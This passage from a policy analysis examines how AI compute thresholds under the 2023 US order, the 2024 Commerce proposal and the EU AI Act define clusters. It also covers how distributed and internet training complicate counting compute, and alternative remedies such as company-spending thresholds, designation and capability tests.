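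The company would still have had to report any model it trained with more than 10^26 operations, because the order's main model threshold didn't mention location. But the government would not have learned about the hardware, which would have given it some early warning of who could train such a model.

The result also depends on the number format used to calculate the "theoretical maximum", and the order didn't specify one. Many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and developers use both in training. If the chips in the example reach 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers, each data centre could exceed the limit by itself.

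In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a more detailed rule (Federal Register, 2024). It dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre and raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s. It also excluded the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for "sparse" calculations, in which a chip skips some of the numbers. Owners would have had to report every quarter, including any cluster they planned to acquire in the next six months. The department thought at most 15 companies were above the thresholds for models and clusters.

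Under that rule, a 400 Gbit/s cable between the two data centres would probably have made them one reportable cluster, although the draft's term "data center networking" could mean only the network inside a data centre. The order behind the proposal was revoked four months later.

### Capacity and use

A cluster's maximum speed, like a boiler's rated thermal input, is the same whether the machine is idle or busy. Heim and Koessler point out that a cluster threshold depends on possessing the infrastructure, which can run finished models as well as train new ones. A fast enough cluster is therefore above the threshold even if its owner uses it only to answer customers' questions.

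The number of operations performed also depends on time and on how well the developer uses the chips. A cluster at the order's limit, running at 40% of its peak speed, takes about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, and one a tenth as fast takes about 290 days. The cluster threshold therefore identified who could train a 10^26-operation model in roughly a month, but a developer willing to wait longer could do it on less hardware. So a capacity threshold can't replace a model threshold, though it can give a regulator notice before a large run starts.

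Under the order, the owner of a cluster that never trained a large model only had to file a report, so including such a cluster was much less of a burden than needlessly including a boiler in the EU ETS.

Apollo Tyres, the case about permanent limits on a boiler's capacity, would also be useful for deciding how many chips to count. Suppose a data centre has 110,000 identical chips but only enough electricity for 60,000 until it gets a larger grid connection. Its maximum speed would be 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s with every chip running, but its current power supply limits it to 6 × 10^19. That limit is easy to check but isn't permanent, so all the chips should count. A scheduling program that never uses more than 60,000 chips would be an even weaker reason to count fewer, because the owner could change the program at any time.

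### How far training now spans several sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) recommends calling training "distributed" when one party uses several sites and "decentralised" when many parties contribute computers in different places. It gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of distributed training. It warns that the trend toward both kinds of training could make threshold splitting easier and large training runs harder for governments to detect.

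Electricity is the main reason for distributed training. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros argued in *Multi-Datacenter Training* (2024) that power, permits and construction times were pushing single-site training towards its limits. In a post about its NeMo training software, the chipmaker NVIDIA calls training across data centres essential as models outgrow the power, cooling and space of one facility. NVIDIA has an interest in this claim because it sells equipment for the purpose, but its customers describe the same problem. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft expects training to spread over several sites as data centres approach the limits of the power grid, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed*. He thinks the sites will need to be fairly close together.

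Few details of training runs are public. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports that Google trained its first Gemini model in several data centres, but the number of sites and the distance between them are unclear. Google also divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* by the research institute Epoch AI, which guesses that there were two to four. The article also mentions a test in which NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

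The usual method is data parallelism, in which each site holds a copy of the model. For each batch of training data, each site uses its own share to calculate how the parameters should change. The sites then exchange their results and apply the combined change, so the copies stay identical. The method works only if the exchange takes little time compared with the calculation.

Epoch AI modelled a training run divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km ring of optical fibre. The run would use 10 gigawatts of power and be far larger than any so far. The sites would take about 5 seconds to process a batch and 0.22 seconds to exchange results, so even if they never did both at once, a run of 100 days would take at most 5 days longer. The network would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. These are estimates for a system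 nobody has built, but they suggest that distance alone won't prevent a company from using its sites as one cluster.

Dividing the hardware in this way wouldn't bring the sites below the old American order's threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s. The smallest site would have 300 MW of power and about 1,530 server racks, each with a maximum speed of 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, for a total of 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, more than five times the threshold. On these figures, only data centres below about 55 MW could stay under it. At that threshold, the order's single-site rule would therefore matter mostly for medium-sized data centres. If lawmakers raised the threshold to keep up with faster chips, the rule would also matter for the largest ones.

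Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus if they can get enough power for it, because long-distance network links can fail and each extra site needs its own permits and staff.

### Training over the internet

Other groups have trained models over the ordinary internet, on computers with different owners. The table lists large public examples. The FLOP figures are estimates from the Commission's formula, 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text.

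| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its training run as the largest of this kind. Each participant was expected to have at least eight powerful NVIDIA chips. Participants trained their own copies of the model for 30 steps without communicating, then sent a summary of the changes that was more than 146 times smaller than the full set. On standard tests, the resulting model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. The comparison is rough, however, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models' data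 and training methods differ.

Training can be divided this way on much less powerful equipment. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributors supplied mostly consumer graphics chips to train Pluralis-8B over 40 days. The model's training error stayed close to that of a conventional comparison run.

Training a model across distant sites sometimes reduces its quality. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a small model on three supercomputers. Communication added only 6% to the work, but the model reached a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for a version trained at one site. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The paper presents the method as a practical way for researchers to combine time on several machines, and doesn't claim that it competes with a single large cluster.

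If infrequent exchanges between clusters make training less efficient, developers need more operations to get the same model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites research in which going from one group of computers to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. A threshold based on a model's training compute would then slightly overstate the abilities of a model trained this way, whereas splitting usually leads to understatement.

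Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the compute needed to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as the leading models. It estimated that the compute used in internet runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, but thought internet runs were unlikely to catch up this decade because the projects would struggle to gather enough chips.

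They could still pass a legal threshold sooner than that. The volunteer science project Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A network that trained a model at that speed would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the EU's model threshold. That speed is only about a fortieth of the order's cluster limit, so a cluster test would probably miss the network even if the law treated all its computers as one cluster.

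### Where to draw the boundary of a cluster

A cluster threshold could group chips by location, by their existing connections, or by the connections they could have. The table applies each rule separately to a few cases, with 300 Gbit/s as the minimum speed for an existing connection.

| Case | Common location | Actual connection | Possible connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two data centres 50 km apart, joined by a fast cable and training one model | Separate | Together | Together |
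| The same two data centres without the cable, each training its own model | Separate | Separate | Together |
| Two unrelated companies in one building with separate networks | Together | Separate | Together |
| Hundreds of contributors on home internet connections | Separate | Separate | Probably separate |

**Common location** is the easiest rule to check, since an inspector needs little more than an address and a list of chips. But it leaves out linked sites, which is a growing problem if developers train across them. It also groups together unrelated tenants who rent space in one building. The 2023 order avoided this by also requiring a fast network, but linked sites still fell outside it because a cluster had to meet both conditions. The order also didn't specify whether a campus with four buildings is one data centre or four, so it could have been unclear how to treat the buildings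 Google used for Gemini 2.5.

A test of **actual connection** is closer to the EU ETS rule. In the first case in the table, the cable plays the same role as the conveyor belt in EPZ. The test gives the wrong result when the cable exists for reasons unrelated to training. A cloud company normally connects its data centres to carry customers' files and web traffic, and the American test included machines connected through other machines. On a literal reading of the 2024 proposal, a cloud company's data centres on several continents could be one cluster, even if they have never worked on the same job.

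The judges in Granarolo faced a similar problem and held that an ordinary energy supply line doesn't join two plants. A cluster rule could likewise treat a link as joining two sites only if the owner built or reserved it for jobs that use both. Epoch AI expects companies to lay fibre specifically for training, so the contracts and network plans for these links would often show their purpose. The owner of a general-purpose network could still use it for training later, and would then have to report the change.

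The minimum speed of 300 Gbit/s is another weakness, because the rule would leave out every internet run in the table. Better methods also keep reducing how much data the sites have to send. Epoch AI describes a technique, DiLoCo, that lets computers work for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, which cuts the bandwidth they need about 500-fold. A speed that separates training networks from ordinary ones today may not do so in a few years. The 2023 order would have helped with this, because it required the Commerce Secretary to update the technical conditions regularly.

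Engineers can also reconfigure a network much faster than a factory operator can move a steam pipe. A rule should therefore count links that are installed and available, even if nobody is using them that day. Otherwise, the same machines could start and stop counting as a cluster between one quarterly report and the next.

A test based on possible connection would work like the common-stack rule for chimneys. It would avoid arguments about how an owner uses a cable, and would apply to two neighbouring data centres even before anyone connected them.

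Without another limit, the rule would combine most of the industry, because almost any two large data centres in the same country could reasonably share a training run. Two boilers, by contrast, can't reasonably share a chimney if they are a kilometre apart. Optical fibre is cheap compared with the data centres it connects. At Epoch AI's prices, installing 50 km of it costs about $3 million, while building a data centre costs about $12 million per megawatt of computing equipment. Distance isn't much of an obstacle either, since a signal takes only about 24 milliseconds to travel the whole 4,800 km ring.

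A law could group data centres by ownership, counting together all those that one company and its affiliates control, whether or not a cable joins them. This rule would resemble Korea's company threshold more than an installation rule, and it would not cover two companies that connect their data centres for a joint project.

For a threshold that only triggers a report, actual connection seems the best of the three. Owners could also report every site above a lower limit, say 10^19 FLOP/s, and its fast links to other sites. The authority could then add up the sites itself and revise the boundary without collecting all the data again. The drawback would be more reports about hardware that never trains a large model.

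### Who can see the total

A developer that rents chips may not possess a cluster, so under the 2023 order the cloud company that owned the cluster would often have reported it instead. The report would have shown the government where the chips were, but not who was using them or for what.

Suppose a developer rents chips from three cloud companies and uses them to perform 5 × 10^25, 4 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations to train one model. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, but no cloud company has a record of more than 5 × 10^25. The developer has to know the total because it plans the run and combines the results. Under a model threshold, it must add up the three amounts itself, and the cloud companies' records only help others check those amounts.

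A cloud company's billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which gives only the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed. For 60,000 chips over 48 days, that is about 2.5 × 10^26, while a developer using 40% of the chips' maximum speed would have performed about 10^26. The bill may also include time when the chips were serving a finished model to users. An authority that only added up bills would therefore overstate the training compute, so it would also need the developer's logs.

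Heim and Koessler note that cloud companies can check a developer's figures without learning its trade secrets. But if the developer trains a model in several clouds, someone also has to match the companies' records. If it trains the model in its own data centres, the only outside records may be electricity bills and chip purchases.

The 2023 order would have closed part of this gap for foreign customers. It required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model and identify that customer. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have had to report such training, verify their customers' identities, and record their names, addresses, sources of payment, contact details and the IP addresses they used.

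Verified identities would let an authority recognise the same customer in three companies' records, which is difficult if each company has only an account name. Payment details could also help show that one parent company was paying for several subsidiaries. The rules on resellers matter because a cloud company may otherwise see only the reseller as its customer.

But identifying customers does not add up the computing they use across sites or companies. The reports would have applied only to foreign customers and, until the department set its own conditions, only to models that needed more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a cluster meeting the single-site test. A foreign customer using the two data centres with 60,000 chips each would have been outside the reporting rule, however large the model. If the customer had used three cloud companies whose clusters all met the test, the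 model might have qualified, but each company would have had to know about work done on the others' chips.

If the authority is to add up reports from several cloud companies, the reporting limit for each company would need to be lower than the limit for the model. If every company reported customers that could have used more than 10^25 operations in a year, all three in the example would report. The most that one customer could use unreported in a year would then be the limit multiplied by the number of companies, or 3 × 10^25 operations for three companies. The authority would also have to remove duplicates, because a reseller and the cloud company behind it might both report the same chips.

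The main objection to a central record of rented computing is confidentiality, because it would show which companies were preparing large models. The Commerce Department described the information it wanted in 2024 as "extremely sensitive". The record would also cover many customers who only run finished models.

A less intrusive option is for the developer to keep one record per model, listing each site and the chips, hours and operations used there. The authority could ask a cloud company to confirm the entry for its site when there was a reason to check. Such a record would fit the AI Act well because the developer already has to calculate the cumulative total. But it wouldn't help the authority find a developer that never notified anyone, so routine reports from cloud companies would still be useful, especially for their largest customers.

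Cloud records help less with training over the internet, where the contributors may own their chips. Epoch AI concludes that such projects limit the reach of regulation that relies on large data centres for enforcement. But public projects can leave good records. In the Covenant run, a validator checked the participants' contributions and chose which ones to use in each round, and the developers published the model's size and the amount of training text. Anyone can estimate the total training compute from those two figures without knowing where the chips were.

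## Is adding up compute the right remedy?

With good enough records, an authority could add up the compute behind a model whoever did the training and wherever they did it. That doesn't settle whether it should. Heim and Koessler compare compute thresholds with the contaminant levels at which the EPA starts a fuller study of ecological risk, and with the 45 million monthly users at which EU law makes online platforms assess their risks. Both are first filters, but neither comparison is about dividing an activity into parts. Borrowing the emissions rule needs an argument of its own, with five premises:

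1. The danger grows with the total compute behind a model.
2. The law can assign compute to one model without drawing arbitrary lines.
3. Somebody can answer for the total.
4. A regulator can check it.
5. The benefit of adding up exceeds the burden.

### Does the danger grow with the total?

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever chimney it comes from, so the emissions of the greenhouse and the laundry add up even though the law counts their boilers separately. The boundary of an installation is mostly an administrative convenience, and regulators could draw it more widely and measure the harm at least as well.

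Compute adds up in this way only inside one model, so without a boundary around the model the total would mean very little.

Within one model, the best support for adding up comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's prediction error. A common form is

E = a × C^(−b),

where E is the part of the error that more training can remove, C is training compute, and a and b come from experiments. Suppose b is 0.05. Doubling the compute then lowers E by about 3%, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. Doubling the fuel in a boiler simply doubles the emissions. Heim and Koessler accept that the links from error to capability and from capability to risk are looser still, which is why they want compute only as a first filter.

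They also raise an objection to adding up the stages of training. The scaling laws describe performance as a function of pre-training compute, so there is no similar evidence that the sum of all the stages predicts performance. The EU ETS converts other greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide at fixed rates before adding them, but there is no fixed rate for converting reinforcement learning compute into pre-training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in pre-training compute, far more than their share of the operations would suggest.

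The reply is that leaving out the later stages is now the bigger error. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports industry observers' estimates that these stages take 10 to 20% of training compute, and many observers expect the share to rise. A sum that treats every operation alike is crude, but it at least changes when developers move effort from one stage to another.

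*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) disputes that training compute is a good proxy for a model's capability. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, and Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. These comparisons use model size instead of training compute, so they overstate how much compute was saved. By the 6 × P × D formula, training Llama-3 8B on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while training Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion takes about 3.8 × 10^24, roughly five times as much. Llama-3 8B still did better with about a fifth of the compute, which supports Hooker's point that better data and methods reduce the compute a developer needs.

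*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP by using about 1.1 × 10^24, and adding up the compute from every stage would not bring the new model over the threshold. Heim and Koessler answer that such progress is gradual and that regulators can move the threshold. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the AI Act requires the Commission to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

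It isn't obvious, though, whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. More efficient methods are a reason to lower it, but the leading models use more compute every year, so it would have to rise if the aim is to single them out. This problem doesn't arise with boilers, because burning a cubic metre of gas emits as much carbon dioxide now as in 2003.

### Compute spent on answering questions

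A developer can also spend compute on inference, running a finished model. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, generally did better the longer it worked on a problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used less compute than the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's vetoed bill.

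Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can typically replace about 99% of the training compute. On that rough estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26.

Heavy inference takes a lot of compute as a mass product but little for someone with one dangerous project. Suppose the smaller model has 100 billion parameters and normally writes 1,000 tokens per answer, which takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. At a thousand times that much compute per answer, 100 million answers a day would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or twice the EU's training threshold every day. A person with a thousand hard questions would need only 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is about six days' work for one H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed.

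Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take inference into account when they calculate compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) objects that the threshold would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. I think the total is also the wrong quantity. A million short questions from different customers use a lot of compute, but they don't make the model more capable. The relevant figure is the compute the model can usefully spend on a single task, and adding that to training compute makes no sense. Inference also has limits. The same paper doubts that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much inference compute could make good use of most of it.

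So the first premise holds only in a narrow form. More training compute generally makes a model more capable if it goes into the same model and the methods stay much the same. This justifies adding up the compute of runs that build on each other, but not treating everything below the threshold as safe.

### Which compute belongs to which model?

When one training run starts from the weights of another, the link between them is a fact about the files, so the law doesn't need to draw an arbitrary line. Ball and Ramakrishnan list cases where no such fact settles whether runs are linked.

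Suppose a training run of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP crashes and has to repeat a tenth of its work. The chips have then performed 1.045 × 10^25 operations, which is over the EU threshold of 10^25, but the repeated work added nothing to the model.

Another case is a model that keeps learning after release. Suppose it starts at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and uses 10^24 a month to serve customers while updating its weights from their conversations. If all of that monthly compute is training, the model passes 10^25 FLOP in the third month. If only a hundredth of it is training, the model takes more than sixteen years to reach that total.

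Hooker adds the case of several models that work together. Three separately trained models of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each may give better answers together than any of them alone. No weights pass between them, so they count as three small models under a test based on weights, but as one system of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP under a test based on the whole system.

It's fair to reply that a legal limit can be arbitrary as long as it is known in advance. The 3 MW limit for small boilers is arbitrary, yet authorities can apply it without much difficulty.

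Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that American states will settle these questions differently, so that a model is above the threshold in one state and below it in another. This objection is harder to answer. The EU is better placed to avoid the problem with AI models than with boilers. National authorities in up to 30 countries decide where an installation ends, but the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models and can apply one answer everywhere.

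### Who answers for it?

A planned project nearly always has someone who can answer for the total, because somebody has to pay for the chips and decide which weights go into the next stage. The objection concerns a chain of unrelated companies, in which nobody planned to reach 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A notification from whichever company takes the model past the threshold would answer this objection, since a company can report a total without having caused all of it.

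The duties that come after the notification are harder to meet. A boiler's operator can cut its emissions at any time by turning it down, but a company that has published a model's weights can't recall them, whatever it later learns about the risk. Someone therefore has to add up the training compute before the weights are published.

### Can a regulator check the total?

A boiler normally has a plate showing its rating. An inspector can read the plate, count the boilers and follow the pipes. Finished training leaves nothing similar to inspect, so an inspector needs the developer's own logs to find out how much text the developer used or how many attempts it discarded.

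The best argument that checking is possible is that training on this scale takes a lot of hardware. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could follow the growth of pre-training by tracking chips and energy. But 10^25 FLOP is no longer a large amount for a big data centre. It takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% of their peak speed. If each chip and its share of the cooling draws 1.4 kilowatts, the training run uses roughly 10 gigawatt-hours, which a 100 MW data centre uses in about four days. A regulator couldn't tell from the electricity bill whether the data centre had spent those days training a model or serving customers.

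Koonin (2026), a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that verification makes enforcement fundamentally different for AI than for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. He is writing about development at the global frontier, where a government may have no access to a rival's data centres. Within the EU, the Commission has more ways to check. It can demand documents and information from providers (European Commission, *Article 91*). It can also have independent experts evaluate a model and can ask for access to the source code (European Commission, *Article 92*).

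An evaluation measures what a model can do, not how much compute went into it, but it can still give the Commission a reason to ask about compute. If a developer reports 10^24 FLOP for a model that performs like others trained with twenty times as much, either the developer has found a much better method or the figure is wrong. The Commission should be able to tell which from the training logs.

The bigger gap is that a developer below the threshold has to notify the Commission only if its model still has high-impact capabilities, and the developer is the first to judge that. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition for systemic risk. A developer that puts its total at 9 × 10^24 and doesn't think its model matches the most advanced ones doesn't send a notification, and nobody checks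 the figure unless something else draws attention to the model. The EU ETS has a similar gap, since a factory operator who thinks the site has 19 MW doesn't apply for a permit, but an inspector who visits about noise or waste water can see the boilers.

Tax authorities also depend on companies' own records, and they manage with audits, penalties and informants. A regulator that suspects a problem could check compute in much the same way, but it would be far worse at discovering totals that nobody has reported. Asking for more reports has a drawback too, because, as Casper and colleagues warn, they can contain sensitive information that might leak.

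### Is it worth the burden?

Whether adding up compute is the right remedy depends mainly on what the total triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if crossing a threshold only means registering a model, a badly set threshold just makes some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended. Heim and Koessler similarly say that a cruder measure should trigger less burdensome duties.

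The burden also reaches smaller companies over time. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million in 2024 and cite a finding that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost $700,000 by about 2031, and a $500,000 risk assessment would rise from 7% of the computing cost to about 70%. Raising the threshold would avoid this, but would also exempt models just as capable as those previously covered.

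The benefit is harder to estimate because the evidence of threshold splitting comes from taxes, farms and power plants, and may not carry over to AI developers. The largest developers would gain little from splitting anyway, since they would have to divide a project of 5 × 10^26 FLOP into at least fifty parts to keep each at or below the 10^25 threshold. An aggregation rule matters most for projects a few times the size of the threshold, which usually belong to developers some way behind the leaders. For them, a short notification seems clearly worth the effort, but a full set of risk duties is harder to justify on total compute alone.

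### Four other remedies

Lawmakers who doubt these premises could use a different test instead of the sum or alongside it. Each alternative makes some ways of dividing a project irrelevant and others more important.

| Remedy | Divisions that stop mattering | Divisions that still matter, or start to |
|---|---|---|
| Spending threshold for companies | Runs, versions, sites, and teacher and student models | Separate companies and calendar years |
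| Designation by the Commission | All of them, once it knows about the model | Users spread over several versions |
| Capability test | All of them, once someone tests the model | Abilities spread over several models |
| Ban on artificial arrangements | Sham subsidiaries and contracts | Any division with a real business reason |

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of individual models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though they offer the figure only as an illustration.

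Placing duties on the company rather than on each model removes most of the counting problems. A company above the limit would have the same duties whether it trained one model or twenty, paused a run, distilled one model into another or relied on inference. It would regularly disclose its findings on all its models, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. The duties could also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's security or a foreign government stealing a training method.

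A company could try to evade the rules by splitting into several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to disregard such separations. In some cases, courts hold owners liable for a company's debts, pool the assets of related bankrupt firms, or treat nominally separate businesses as one employer. They expect such tools to work well here because so few firms are at the frontier that an evasive split would be obvious. This is persuasive for companies spending a billion dollars a year, but it doesn't help with the chain of three unrelated companies, which really are separate and where a stage might cost $3.5 million.

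Under the sample text, a company can also stay below the limit by spreading its spending over time. If it spends $900 million on a single model in each of two calendar years, it stays below the limit in both, although the project costs $1.8 billion. A cumulative count of training compute doesn't have this weakness. Adding up spending over three years would fix it, but would also cover some companies that have since cut their spending.

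Spending isn't always easier to count than computing operations. Casper and colleagues note that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, leaves out the cost of training the stronger model that DeepSeek partly distilled it from. They recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, because each can catch what the other misses. A cost threshold would count human-written data, for instance, which is expensive but takes no compute.

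The main weakness of a rule for large companies is that it will miss dangerous abilities if they spread to cheap models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to the risks from models behind the frontier.

They also mention a hybrid, in which training one model above a compute threshold brings the whole company under regulation. This deserves more attention than they give it, because it reduces the incentive to split. Once a developer has one model above the threshold, it gains nothing by keeping the next one below. The authority would still have to add up compute correctly, but only once for each company.

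### Designation below the threshold

The test in Article 51 of the AI Act is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose model has these capabilities must notify the Commission even if the training took less compute. A provider that splits its compute therefore still has this duty, but the duty is harder to prove without the presumption.

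*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article by the American law firm Fenwick, argues that a student model trained by distillation with less than 10^25 FLOP may be nearly as capable as its teacher, and that the Act can still cover it on the basis of its capabilities.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the criteria, begins with the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. The cost, time or energy of training can stand in for compute, which is useful where the logs are incomplete. The European Commission also mentions capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools. According to the copy of recital 111 published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the decision should rest on an overall assessment.

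This is the best answer in current EU law to a divided project, because how the developer divided the training does not directly affect what the finished model can do. The Commission still has to find the model and gather enough evidence to justify treating it like the most advanced ones. It also needs a provider to hold responsible, and it is uncertain whether the later companies in the chain qualify. A provider can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, so each designation may bring more work.

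Counting users also creates a boundary problem. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examine this kind of measure for the Commission's research centre in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. A developer might offer nearly the same model under three names, each with 20 million users. The model's reach would be 60 million if the versions were counted together, but only 20 million each if they were counted separately. The Commission can consider all three in an overall assessment, but a fixed user threshold would need an aggregation rule.

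### Testing what the model can do

A capability test directly measures the abilities people worry about, whether they came from one training run or ten, from a teacher model, or from better methods. The result depends on how long the model may work on each problem, so the test has to set a limit on inference. Capability tests are also harder to run than a count of operations, and a developer can't run them before training begins, which is why Heim and Koessler put them second.

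Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection is that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look. At present, the public relies on developers for much of the testing that would find such abilities. A duty to test would help, but it would need another threshold to determine who must test. Compute is one of the few measures available early enough to set that threshold.

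Abilities can also be spread over several models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with one very capable model that can act on its own but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might pass a test that the two together would fail. Examiners would have to decide which models belong to the system and test them together, along with the system's tools.

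Hooker proposes combining several measures into an index of risk and giving extra scrutiny to the top 5 to 10% of models each year. This cutoff adjusts as the technology improves, but it depends on what counts as one model. Suppose regulators examine the top 5% of 200 models, or ten models. If the leading developer publishes ten slight variations of its best model, they could take up nearly every place and leave its competitors unexamined. Counting each family of models once would prevent this, but regulators would then have to define a family.

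### Banning artificial arrangements

A general ban on avoidance doesn't have to list techniques, so it can cover ones that nobody foresaw. The abuse principle from Granarolo already does this in EU law, at least for sham transactions. The risk of losing in court may also deter some schemes.

A ban on splitting training to avoid the threshold has a narrow reach, though. It suits the case of a parent company that gives three empty subsidiaries a third of a training run each. It doesn't suit a company that distils a small model because small models are cheaper to run, since that company would probably do the same without a threshold. It also doesn't suit unrelated companies that build on each other's published work. A ban also favours developers who keep a file of business reasons, which are rarely hard to find in AI training.

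A ban on artificial arrangements also cannot replace a rule on what to add up. A court that disregards a sham treats the three subsidiaries as one developer, but it still has to decide whether the discarded runs, the synthetic data and the teacher model count toward that developer's total. If the law doesn't settle that, the court could find that the arrangement was artificial but be unable to tell whether it avoided any obligation.
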